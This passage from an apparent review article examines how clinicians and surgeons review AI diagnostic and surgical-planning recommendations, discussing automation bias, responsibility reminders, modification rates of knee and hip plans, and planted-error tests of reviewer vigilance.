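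*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with 20 Dutch radiologists who looked for lung nodules on seven CT scans. The radiologists assessed each scan alone, then saw the AI's findings and could revise their assessment. For half of them, the display also described each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location. These radiologists trusted the system less after using it, perhaps because the descriptions didn't always fit the estimated risk of cancer. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many assessments they changed, but with ten radiologists in each, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't establish whether the changes were improvements.

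All 20 radiologists also saw how confident the AI was, so the study can't show whether that information helped. When the AI labelled a nodule malignant with "high" confidence, the chance that it was malignant was 38%, compared with 25% for "low" confidence. A radiologist who took "high" in its everyday sense would greatly overestimate the risk. The clinicians in the selective-prediction experiment saw precise scores out of 100, and wrong scores still misled them.

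### Training and reminders

Ewals and colleagues also compared two tutorials. One explained what the AI could do and where it tended to fail, and the other added questions with feedback. Both improved the radiologists' understanding of the system, but the choice of tutorial made no significant difference to how many assessments they changed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians also receive training in AI. Physicians could get that benefit by using good advice more effectively, without catching more bad advice. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

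Cognitive forcing, a more intrusive approach, interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's judgement, for example by making people commit to their own before they see it. According to *AI Watchdog*, it has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But the same summary includes an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds more widely, the people who most need cognitive forcing would benefit least from it.

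Telling physicians that they are responsible doesn't seem to help either, unless the reminder comes at the right moment. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Each physician gave a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons, and could revise if the two differed. The four groups of 24 differed only in what the software told them about responsibility:

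| What physicians were told | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Responsibility reminders when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The benefit of the timed reminders was 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The drop in the group with shared responsibility could be due to chance. Physicians in these two groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and all four groups started with similar accuracy. The reminders therefore seem to have affected which diagnoses physicians revised, not just how many.

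This result is promising, but it comes from one small online experiment, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that physicians might learn to ignore the reminders. Also, when a physician and the AI agreed, the software went straight to the next case, so the reminders could never expose an error that both had made. Poor ultrasound pictures and copied diagnoses cause that kind of error. A hospital could address this by also asking for a second look at a random sample of the cases where physician and AI agree.

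### Would the tool do better alone?

Some results suggest that an AI's answers get worse when a clinician reviews them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a physician made the final diagnosis.

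Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, but their physicians came much closer to the AI, scoring 85% and 82% against 87% for the AI alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though the AI's average came from only 30 responses. The researchers credit their program's design for the improvement, but their participants also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case without measurably improving on the AI's answers. If newer models are more accurate, a reviewer will find it even harder to meet the break-even condition.

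There are good reasons to keep the reviewer despite this evidence. In written cases, the AI receives a tidy summary of the history, examination and test results, so the "AI alone" score already depends on a clinician's work. In practice, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on written cases because they have trained on similar texts. In the thyroid experiment, the tool couldn't have made the biopsy decision alone, because it didn't distinguish two shades of grey that the guideline treats differently.

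The balance also depends on which cases the tool gets wrong. The model in the selective-prediction experiment made 135 predictions for 45 patients, chosen to be broadly representative. On 28 of those predictions, it was right only about 10% of the time. Clinicians made the right treatment decision on those 28 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time after seeing the model's wrong prediction. Their review therefore added about 11 correct decisions out of 28. The model was right about 91% of the time on the other 107 predictions, so review would raise overall accuracy unless clinicians scored below roughly 80% on those. The main analysis doesn't cover those 107 predictions, but 80% is a fairly low threshold. It would be much higher for a tool that made fewer errors.

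Finally, the same accuracy can lead to different amounts of harm. Withholding wrong predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy, but they still left more patients untreated than they had without AI. A score for diagnostic reasoning also doesn't measure what happens to patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the program had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and its reply acknowledged the mistake. That correction might make no difference to a patient, or it might prevent a series of unnecessary tests.

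A fairer comparison would follow ordinary patients from the first examination to the outcome and record the tool's own answer before anyone changed it. Li and Wang recommend a similar approach for thyroid tools, comparing current care with the same care plus AI, including how clinicians take the images, interpret them and act afterwards.

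## Surgical planning experiments: what AI assistance does to the plan

A surgical plan is harder to evaluate than a diagnosis because it combines several choices, such as which operation to do and how much tissue to remove, and two good surgeons may plan the same case differently. Researchers who test planning software therefore have to decide what counts as a good plan. They have mostly studied whether plans improve on average, not what surgeons do when the software is wrong.

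### Lung operations planned from a 3D model

Surgeons treat early lung cancer by removing either a whole lobe of the lung (lobectomy) or a smaller section of one (segmentectomy). They have to tie off the blood vessels that serve the part they remove, and these vessels branch differently from person to person. Surgeons work out the branching by scrolling through the flat slices of a CT scan. InferOperate Thorax, a program from the Chinese company Infervision, finds the vessels and airways on the scan and draws them as a 3D model, but the surgeon still chooses the operation.

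*Artificial intelligence driven 3D reconstruction for enhanced lung surgery planning*, by Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), tested the program with ten surgeons from three Chinese hospitals. (This is a different team from the one behind the hip-planning program.) Each surgeon planned the same 140 past operations twice, with and without the 3D model, at least 28 days apart. The surgeons were randomly assigned to start with or without the model. For each patient, they filled in a form on the anatomy and chose a procedure, without knowing which operation the patient had had. Three senior surgeons set the reference answers from the scans, surgical videos, operating logs and 3D models built by hand.

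| | Without the model | With the model | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical variants identified correctly (median per case) | 78% | 87% | 41% |
| Correct procedure chosen | 77% | 85% | 35% |
| Surgeon fully confident in the procedure | 57% | 67% | |

The article's headline figure for both accuracy gains is 8%, meaning percentage points. Median planning time also fell by 63 seconds, or 25%. The program takes about four minutes to build each model, but nobody has to watch it.

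The model reduced some mistakes much more than others. Plans to remove the wrong spot fell by 73%, and plans that left too small a margin around the tumour fell by 51%. Plans to remove more lung than necessary fell by only 2%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The surgeons knew when they had the model, and some had a stake in the result. All ten are among the article's authors, and one helped design the study. Seven other authors work for Infervision, which partly funded the research, and the study supported the product's application for approval in China. However, university departments outside the research team handled the data and statistics, and all ten surgeons identified the anatomy more accurately with the model.

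It is less clear that patients benefit. Chen and colleagues note that surgeons correct most anatomical mistakes during the operation, and that the only randomised trial of such models found no significant difference in operating time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of past operations by Geng and colleagues. Surgeons who had planned a segmentectomy with an AI model carried out the planned procedure in 97.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for those who had planned on flat CT images. Other outcomes were largely similar. The higher rate could mean that the plans were better or that surgeons were more reluctant to depart from them.

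### When the 3D model was wrong

Surgeons reported a poor reconstruction in 14 of the 1,400 readings with the model. The tumour hid a structure in six of these, the smaller branches looked wrong in four, and the model showed veins as arteries in two. The other two reconstructions were unclear for reasons the surgeons didn't describe. The surgeons still identified 82% of the anatomy correctly in these readings, possibly because they went back to the scan when they saw that the model was poor.

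Surgeons probably didn't report every fault. Ten surgeons saw each model, so a fault that everyone reported would have produced ten complaints, but the most common complaint came up only six times. Only two readings led to a complaint about veins shown as arteries, so at least eight of the ten surgeons who saw any model with that fault didn't complain about it. Some of them may have noticed the fault and worked around it, since the questionnaire asked how satisfied they were, not whether they had found errors. The article's 99% satisfaction rate therefore doesn't mean that 99% of the models were right.

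The average gain of eight points is what remains after subtracting the choices the model spoiled from those it corrected. Chen and colleagues report that corrections outweighed misleading effects more clearly in lobectomy cases, and they warn that the model could mislead surgeons about patients who might be suitable for segmentectomy.

They see less danger in the anatomical part of the task, because the program displays the vessels and leaves the surgeon to interpret them. This is reasonable, since a surgeon can compare a vessel in the model with the same vessel on the scan. But a vein wrongly drawn as an artery looks as convincing as any other vessel. Yacoub, Shweiki and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, warn that software trained on typical anatomy may misclassify unusual vessels, and so mislead surgeons in the cases where they most need help. In Chen's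 experiment, the less common variants tended to show larger gains, which is encouraging, but the rarest ones hardly appeared in the sample.

### Whole plans, marked by experts

OrthoPilot leaves less of the planning to the surgeon. It uses a language model to search a patient's hospital records and the medical literature, then recommends diagnoses, operations and rehabilitation. Its developers tested it on 1,870 complex cases at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai and reported the results in a preprint, *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

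Thirty orthopaedic physicians took part, divided into junior, mid-level and senior groups. Each group covered all the cases, so each physician handled 187 on average. The physicians made three diagnoses and a surgical plan for each case, once with OrthoPilot and once without, at least six weeks apart.

Fifteen senior surgeons graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. At least three of them scored each plan from 1 to 10 on five criteria: the surgical approach, the method of fixing the bone or joint, preparation for risks, fit to the patient, and feasibility. The final score was a weighted sum of the five. This method suits surgery better than comparing each plan with a single right answer, because two different plans can both score well.

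Junior physicians' average score rose from 5.8 without OrthoPilot to 6.7 with it, and the mid-level and senior groups improved too. Li and colleagues also defined the top quarter of unassisted plans as high quality and the bottom quarter as low quality. By those standards, 34% of plans made with OrthoPilot were high quality and 15% were low quality.

These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.785 to 5.802 for the juniors' unassisted average. With 1,870 cases, an interval that narrow would normally mean nearly all their plans scored within half a point of one another. A rise of almost a full point would then have lifted almost every junior plan above the unassisted range, and the share of high-quality plans should have grown by much more than nine percentage points. The interval may measure something other than the variation between plans.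 The quality categories suggest a worthwhile but moderate improvement.

Physicians could have earned the higher scores just by copying OrthoPilot's drafts, particularly on preparation for risks, where a language model can easily produce a thorough list.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had 81 physicians work through 307 past cases, first unaided and then, a month later, with OrthoPilot's output. OrthoPilot's own diagnoses were right 76.4% of the time. Depending on their level of experience, physicians were right 52.5% to 60.9% of the time without the tool and 65% to 68% with it, but they would have done better still by copying its diagnoses. The accuracy formula implies that even the most accurate group ended up with a wrong diagnosis in at least 11% of the cases where OrthoPilot was right, and in more if the group corrected any of OrthoPilot's errors.

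The comparison somewhat favours OrthoPilot because its developers trained it on data from other patients at the same hospital, so it may have learned how doctors there tend to word and classify diagnoses. Still, the result looks like the automation neglect that Rajpurkar described in radiologists.

OrthoPilot was also tested in routine care in an eight-month randomised trial with 8,240 inpatients. Physicians' ratings of their own effort fell from 67 to 49 on a standard workload questionnaire. Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is if the physicians no longer had to hunt through records, but the ratings would also fall if they had stopped thinking the plans through.

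### Surgeons who answered twice

Surgeons disagree about when stomach cancer is too advanced to remove. *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability* (Gęca, Roviello and colleagues, 2025) surveyed surgeons around a European conference in 2024. After 58 surgeons had answered, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o and showed the surgeons its answers, labelled as AI output. The second round drew 48 responses.

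The table shows some of the answers that became more common. The first three changes are statistically significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05, and the last three are only trends.

| Answer, in simplified form | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph nodes outside the area of the operation makes a tumour unresectable | 46% | 75% | 0.005 |
| For a tumour where the gullet meets the stomach, remove the whole stomach | 46% | 68% | 0.031 |
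| If drug treatment has worked, a more conservative approach is justified | 9% | 25% | 0.034 |
| Only centres that monitor their results and have few complications should remove several organs at once | 60% | 77% | 0.094 |
| If cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen, operate only if it can all be removed | 9% | 21% | 0.095 |
| Unclear margins make a tumour unresectable only if visible cancer would remain | 24% | 40% | 0.097 |

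The survey had 25 questions on treatment with about 150 listed answers, and support for 13 of those answers changed significantly. Twelve of the changes moved toward ChatGPT's recommendations. The other was a rise in support for removing the lower gullet in patients with certain tumours, which ChatGPT had not recommended. With so many comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance.

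Six of the 13 changes came from one question, about which organs a standard operation can leave alone. Gęca and colleagues misread some of these answers in their text, presenting the figures for the pancreas, liver and abdominal lining as growing support for inspecting those structures during keyhole examination, but the question wasn't about that.

The survey can't show how much of the change ChatGPT caused. No group answered twice without seeing ChatGPT's answers, so the changes could also reflect second thoughts or conversations with colleagues. The responses were anonymous and ten fewer surgeons completed the second round, so some of the apparent changes of mind may reflect who dropped out. Surgeons also chose "other" 101 times across 23 questions in the first round, but never in the second. Either the form had changed or surgeons had become less willing to write their own answers, and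 both would have increased support for the listed answers without ChatGPT.

Even a clear effect would be hard to judge, because surgeons disagree about the right answers. Gęca and colleagues describe the changes as a move towards guidelines, but warn that following the AI strictly could deny some patients surgery that might cure them.

### Approving an answer, then seeing an expert's

Leon and colleagues came closer to testing whether surgeons can recognise a bad recommendation. Leivaditis and colleagues report that Leon's team asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable.

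Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was over-acceptance of plausible but incorrect reasoning. Over-acceptance here means that a surgeon approved some aspect of a model's answer on first reading, then withdrew that approval after seeing what an expert had written. No surgeon used the answers to treat a patient.

The two percentages don't show by themselves that surgeons were too lenient. If three-quarters of the ratings were favourable at first, surgeons withdrew about one in ten of their approvals and about one in ten of their objections. They would have been equally unreliable in both directions, and more ratings would have turned negative only because more had started out positive. The experts' answers could also have anchored the surgeons, leading them to mark down a reasonable alternative because it differed from theirs.

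The experiment still shows why reading an answer carefully may not be enough. The surgeons' only task was to judge the answers, and they changed about a tenth of their ratings once they could compare them with an independent answer.

### Agreement without checking

Some studies compare clinicians' decisions with an AI's without showing the clinicians its advice. They often report high agreement as a sign that the AI could support decisions. *When Should I Be Associating a Lateral Extra‐Articular Procedure* (Giusti, Susca and colleagues, 2025) examines operations to rebuild the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Surgeons sometimes add a second procedure on the outer side of the knee to stop it from twisting. Twenty-two experienced surgeons decided whether to add it in 40 hypothetical cases, and the researchers compared their decisions with a program's recommendations.

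The surgeons agreed with the program 93% of the time when it recommended the extra procedure and 71% of the time when it advised against it. Overall agreement was 83%, but a program that recommended the procedure to everyone would already have matched these surgeons' decisions 66% of the time. The program was also trained partly on expert surgeons' decisions, so it may have picked up their habits, good or bad.

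Giusti and colleagues then used the pattern of agreement to build a score for deciding who should have the extra procedure. A patient gets ten points for a positive pivot-shift test, a sign that the knee slips when it rotates, and ten points for being male. Thirteen points is a "strong recommendation", so a 25-year-old man reaches it even if his test is negative. The article cites research suggesting that men have more instability after surgery. But the study itself found only that surgeons and the program agreed more often about men, which is not a reason to give them the extra procedure.

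*Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2026) compared anaesthetists' choices for 1,965 patients in Mexico and Italy with ChatGPT's recommendations. The options were general anaesthesia, regional anaesthesia (numbing part of the body) or both. ChatGPT's recommendation matched the anaesthetist's choice in 84.6% of cases. The researchers ran ChatGPT afterwards, so the anaesthetists had no advice from it to check.

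The disagreements also don't show who was right. ChatGPT often preferred a nerve block for shoulder surgery where the anaesthetist had used general anaesthesia. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues point out that the patient may have refused to stay awake, or the hospital may have lacked someone skilled in the block, and ChatGPT had no information about either.

Studies like these could provide a baseline for measuring a tool's influence. The knee surgeons made their decisions without seeing the recommendations, and disagreed with about 17% of them. If similar surgeons saw the recommendations first and rejected only 5%, the program probably changed their decisions in many of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Researchers would still need a reference standard to tell whether the changes were improvements.

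### Plans that are wrong on purpose

The experiments with lung models and OrthoPilot, and the stomach-cancer survey, all used the software's own output. The researchers didn't deliberately put errors in some of the plans to test whether surgeons would notice, as others have done with mammograms and written diagnoses. We therefore can't work out *d*, the chance that a surgeon corrects a wrong plan, from the average gains.

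Leivaditis and colleagues describe a diagnostic experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of knee-ligament injury. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 diagnoses, came from automation bias, meaning that clinicians followed incorrect AI advice. A surgical planning study that reported only the improvement would miss this new source of error.

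Surgeons may also catch some faults in a plan much more easily than others, and an average score doesn't show how often they catch each kind. A plan for the wrong lobe should be obvious to anyone who looks at the scan. A landmark a few millimetres out of place could shift every measurement that depends on it, and the finished plan would still look tidy. A missing vessel may be the hardest to spot, because the surgeon has to find something on the scan that the model doesn't show.

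A test with planted faults would be feasible and would put no patient at risk, because surgeons could work on old scans. If Chen's team had altered seven of their 140 lung models, only 5% of the models would have been wrong, but ten surgeons would have produced 70 readings of faulty models. If the surgeons had caught half the faults, the 95% confidence interval would have run from roughly 38% to 62%, or somewhat wider because the same surgeons and faults recur. That is precise enough to distinguish surgeons who catch half the faults from those who catch hardly any. Having the surgeons also read the same scans without the model would show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway.

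## Surgical planning records: how often surgeons change the proposed plan

Planning software can store both the plan it proposed and the plan the surgeon approved, so the surgeon's edits can be tracked. The simplest summary of these edits is the modification rate, the share of proposed plans that the surgeon changes before approving them. Records from knee and hip surgery suggest that a high rate is not reliable evidence of careful checking, nor a low rate of passive verification.

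### Default plans for knee replacement

Knee surgeons were checking other people's plans before anyone used AI to produce them. In a total knee replacement, the surgeon cuts off the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and covers the remaining bone with metal parts. Some surgeons position the cuts with disposable guides that a manufacturer shapes to fit the patient's bones. The company builds a 3D model from a scan and prepares a default plan. It makes the guides after the surgeon edits and approves the plan. The surgeon can change 14 settings, seven for each bone: the size of the metal part, its three angles and its position in three directions.

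Surgeons change most of the plans proposed to them. Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022) summarise the earlier evidence in *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*. In *Preoperative corrections are required for planning of patient-specific instrumentation*, Okada, Teramoto and colleagues (2017) examined the plans for 45 operations and found that 41 (91.1%) required changes.

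That figure may make the defaults sound worse than they were, because a plan counts as changed if the surgeon alters a single setting. If surgeons altered each of 14 settings in 16% of plans, independently of the others, 91% of plans would contain at least one change.

Pietsch, Djahani and colleagues (2013) studied 50 cases in *Patient-specific total knee arthroplasty*. A company technician did most of the planning, and the surgeon then spent eight minutes on average correcting the proposed plan. The team concluded that surgeons should not accept the default plan blindly, because they would then have to make significantly more changes during the operation.

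Schotanus and colleagues reviewed the records of 293 patients in *Patient-specific instruments for total knee arthroplasty can accurately predict the component size* (2017). The plans that surgeons had corrected predicted the implanted sizes in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 80% for the default plans. The corrections probably improved the plans, but the comparison favours the corrected plans because the company made the cutting guides from them, so surgeons were already cutting the bone to fit the sizes in those plans.

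### The same 40 plans, edited by four surgeons

Surgeons vary widely in how they edit the same plan. In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size*, Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues (2020) gave four senior Dutch surgeons the same 40 default plans three times within two weeks, in a different order each time. The surgeons couldn't see their own earlier answers or each other's. The table shows how many of the 40 cases each surgeon changed.

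| Setting | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Surgeon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the shin-bone cut | 36 | 40 | 1 | 19 |
| Side-to-side position of the shin part | 37 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Forward or backward tilt of the thigh part | 18 | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Size of the thigh part | 8 | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Size of the shin part | 13 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| Slope of the shin part, rotation of either part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

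The patients and the defaults were the same for everyone, so these differences come from the surgeons. Surgeon 2 changed the depth of the shin-bone cut in all 40 cases, which looks more like a standing preference than a response to separate errors. Surgeon 3 changed the size of the thigh part more often than surgeons 1 and 2 did, despite making the fewest changes overall, so fewer changes may not mean less attention.

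Surgeons also disagreed with their own earlier plans for the same patient. In 52 cases, one of the four surgeons changed the size of the thigh part for a patient. In only 13 of these did all of that surgeon's plans for the patient show the same size, and in the other 39 they differed by one size. Schoenmakers and colleagues call the agreement on size excellent, which is fair for the sample as a whole, since plans for the same knee rarely differed by more than one size. But an edit that the surgeon may well reverse the following week is weak evidence that the default was wrong, because both sizes may have been acceptable.

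All four surgeons left three of the settings unchanged, which Schoenmakers and colleagues attribute to a general consensus about those settings. The record would look the same if the surgeons had skipped them, and the statistics would show perfect agreement in either case. The researchers acknowledge that surgeons can score highly for agreement by making no changes.

### A model that learns each surgeon's edits

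If surgeons' edits are partly habits, software should be able to predict them. Lambrechts and colleagues collected the default and approved versions of 5,409 knee plans from 39 surgeons and trained separate models for each surgeon. Lambrechts works for Materialise, the Belgian company that supplied the default plans in the Dutch experiment and would benefit from plans that need less editing.

To predict the values the surgeon would approve, the models used the default settings, the positions of landmarks on the bones, the bones' shape, and measurements such as how far the metal part overhung the bone. For example, if a surgeon tended to choose a smaller part whenever the default overhung the bone, the model could learn to propose the smaller part from the start.

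The researchers then tested the models on 1,465 plans held out of training. They counted one correction for each half-millimetre, half-degree or implant size by which a proposal differed from the approved plan, so moving a cut by two millimetres counted as four. The default plans averaged 7.13 corrections and the AI plans 3.76. The proposed size of the thigh part matched the approved size in 82.2% of the AI plans, up from 68.4% of the default plans. For the shin part, the match rate rose from 73.1% to 85.0%.

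A fall from 7.13 to 3.76 is a reduction of 47.3%, but the article reports 39.7%. The researchers seem to have averaged each surgeon's percentage reduction, since they give the 39.7% its own standard deviation, of 22.9 points. The two methods can give different results. For example, if one surgeon's corrections fall from 10 to 5 and another's from 2 to 1.6, the reductions of 50% and 20% average 35%, but the mean number of corrections falls from 6 to 3.3, or by 45%. In the study, as in this example, surgeons who edited heavily tended to have larger percentage reductions. The 39.7% is therefore a better guide to what a typical surgeon might gain, while the 47.3% measures the overall reduction in editing.

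For two of the 39 surgeons, the AI plans were no better than the defaults. These two made only 1.0 and 2.68 corrections per plan, which gave the models little to learn from. The surgeons may have agreed with the defaults or may not have examined them closely.

The researchers compared the AI plans with plans that surgeons had already approved after starting from the default, so no surgeon in this study reviewed or edited an AI plan. Complacency about the AI therefore can't explain the lower number of corrections, but a surgeon who started from the AI plan might settle on different values. The time saved is also unknown. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that fewer corrections could shorten planning, but checking 14 settings takes time even if the surgeon changes none of them. No later trial appears to have given surgeons these plans to edit.

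Such a trial would also have to account for the risk that the software learns a surgeon's errors. Suppose a surgeon habitually cuts the shin bone a millimetre too deep. When she starts from a default, she has to enter the extra millimetre each time, and a colleague could spot the pattern in her edits. If the software has learned from those edits, the extra millimetre is already in the plan. She approves it unchanged, so the record contains no disagreement. Her review is then a weak check, because she is judging the plan by the same preferences that produced it.

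Lambrechts and colleagues propose removing cases from the training data if the patient did badly or the surgeon departed from the plan during the operation. That would help with mistakes that have visible consequences, but a cut that is slightly too deep may not have any for years.

### When the surgeon changes nothing

In the series by Lu and colleagues, the hip surgeon accepted all 95 AI plans without changes. Even allowing for chance, a surgeon with that record probably changes fewer than 4% of such plans. All the patients had hips deformed by dysplasia or an old infection, so these weren't easy cases.

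The surgeon did depart from the plans in the operating room. Judging by the percentages that Lu and colleagues report, 15 patients received a cup at least two sizes away from the planned one. Timing may therefore explain part of the contrast with the knee plans. A knee surgeon who wants a different cut has to say so before the company makes the guides, whereas a hip surgeon can approve the plan and choose another cup during the operation.

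One of the unmodified plans also shows that a surgeon can read a plan closely without editing it. The patient was a 70-year-old woman with a severely dislocated hip, whose thigh bone was too narrow inside for even the smallest stem. The surgical team noticed this and prepared to reconstruct the bone. In the operation, the surgeon cut the thigh bone and implanted parts of exactly the planned sizes. A log would record this as approval without changes, although the plan had clearly influenced the team's preparations.

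A rate of zero means that if any of the plans contained an error the surgeon could have seen on screen, the review didn't remove it.

### Changes after approval

Knee surgeons also change plans after approving them. In *Does the use of patient-specific instrumentation improve resource use*, a multicentre study of knee guides, surgeons adjusted the bone cuts in 39.1% of operations. They mainly changed the height of the shin-bone cut, the setting the Dutch surgeons changed most often on screen. The implanted size matched the plan in 82.6% of cases for the thigh component and 81.2% for the shin component.

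A late change doesn't necessarily mean that the surgeon missed something earlier. *人工智能三维重建辅助规划胸腔镜肺段切除术的应用价值* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compared surgeons' plans with video of 38 keyhole operations to remove a section of lung. The surgeons had written the plans themselves, using a 3D model that AI had built from each patient's CT scan. Each part of the plan, such as which arteries to divide or which side to approach from, matched the operation in 87% to 95% of cases, but all the parts matched in only 26 of the 38 (68.4%).

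Zheng and colleagues give three main reasons for the mismatches. The software had missed or misclassified a vessel or airway, the lung was stuck to the chest wall or its lobes had not separated properly, or lymph nodes were hard to free from surrounding structures. Only the first is an error in the model that a surgeon might have caught by going back to the scan. They don't report how many cases had each cause, so we can't tell from the 12 mismatches how well the surgeons had checked.

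### Outliers that the surgeons may never have seen

*Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that proposes bone cuts for robot-assisted knee replacement. Its results seem at first to show surgeons catching the model's errors. For each of 209 knees, the robot's software calculated four gaps that the model's plan would leave between the bones, on the inner and outer sides with the leg straight and with it bent. The target for each gap was almost always 18 millimetres, the combined thickness of the parts that have to fit in it.

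The model missed the target by more than two millimetres in 55 of the 836 gaps. In the surgeons' final plans, 45 of those 55 gaps (81.8%) were within two millimetres of the target. Hu and colleagues describe these outliers as corrected, but they ran the model on records of past operations, and nothing in their account suggests the surgeons had seen its plans.

The result therefore shows that surgeons working without the model usually got close to the target where the model had not. If they had started from the model's plan, they might have done the same or might have anchored on it. A gap that misses the target should be one of the easier errors to catch, since the robot's software displays the gaps as numbers and the surgeon knows the target. To judge whether a surgeon's review would improve the model's plans overall, one would also need to know how many of the model's 781 good gaps were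 worse in the surgeons' plans.

The study is more useful for showing how strongly the modification rate depends on the surgeon's standards. A surgeon who required all four gaps to be within one millimetre of the target would have had to change 119 of the model's 209 plans (57%), while one who accepted two millimetres would have changed 34 (16%), even if both had checked every number. Hu and colleagues chose the one-millimetre limit for practical reasons and note that nobody has established how large a deviation matters to patients.

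### Two surgeons with the same modification rate

Suppose two surgeons each review the same 100 plans, of which 10 are wrong, and each edits 12. The numbers are invented.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans edited | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Wrong plans corrected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right plans edited | 2 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Wrong plans approved | 0 | 10 |

Suppose two surgeons each review 100 proposed plans, ten of which contain errors. Surgeon A corrects all ten and changes two others out of preference. Surgeon B adjusts 12 good plans to suit her habits and approves all ten bad ones. A hospital that looked only at the modification rate would see 12% for both.

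The same point holds in general. If *a* is the share of plans that are right, *w* the share of wrong plans that the surgeon edits, and *r* the share of right plans that she edits, then:

**modification rate = (1 − *a*)*w* + *ar***

If a surgeon changes 12% of plans and 90% of the plans are right, *w* can be anything from 0 to 1, with *r* falling from 13% to 2% as *w* rises. A hospital usually doesn't know *a* either. *w* is only an upper limit on the chance that she corrects a wrong plan (*d* in the earlier formula), because she may edit a wrong plan without fixing it.

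A low edit rate is somewhat more informative than a high one. If 10 plans in 100 are wrong and a surgeon edits only 4, she corrected at most 4 of the 10. But a surgeon who edits 90 may have changed the cut depth in each and missed every implant that was the wrong size.

If surgeons change fewer plans after a software update, the plans may have improved, or the surgeons may be checking them less closely. The low correction rate in the echocardiography trial is ambiguous in the same way. A developer who measures success by fewer edits would count the drop as an improvement in either case.

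### How to measure whether surgeons are checking

Planted errors would measure vigilance directly, and they would be safe to use with knee guides because the company doesn't make the guide until the surgeon approves the plan. The software could put a fault in one plan in 50 and reveal it as soon as the surgeon clicked "approve". Surgeons would have to know that this could happen, which might make them more watchful than usual. Bainbridge's warning about making real machines fail on purpose also applies here. A hospital worried about losing surgeons' trust could use past cases instead, as with the lung models.

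A hospital could also ask surgeons to plan a random sample of cases before they see the software's proposal. This would give a baseline for how often they would disagree with it, like the one from the knee-ligament study. Surgeons' own inconsistency limits how precise this baseline can be. In the Dutch experiment, a surgeon's repeated plans for the same patient differed on the size of the thigh part in 39 of 160 instances (24%), even though the surgeon started from the same default each time. A hospital would need to measure that variation first, then look for disagreement beyond it.

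Researchers could also measure how much the software's proposal influences surgeons without having to decide which plan is right. For half the patients, chosen at random, the software would propose a shin-bone cut one millimetre deeper, with both depths well within the acceptable range. If surgeons chose the depth independently of the proposal, the approved plans in the two groups would have the same average depth. If the averages differed by 0.8 millimetres, surgeons would have let 80% of an arbitrary change stand. This method would not measure how often surgeons catch a dangerous error.

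Independent experts could judge whether edits are improvements by comparing the proposed and edited plans without knowing which is which. They would also have to review some unedited plans to find errors that the surgeons missed.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Surgeon Dominated Design Can Improve the Accuracy of Patient-Specific Instruments*, tried to measure the value of the surgeon's involvement in another way, by comparing ten knees with guides designed by engineers to 14 with guides designed by surgeons. Errors in the bone cuts were 0.33 millimetres smaller with the surgeons' guides. But the two groups came one after the other, so the team may simply have improved with practice. The study also measured only how accurately the guides cut the bone, so it doesn't show whether the surgeons' plans were better.

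### When the surgeon's choice is the reference standard

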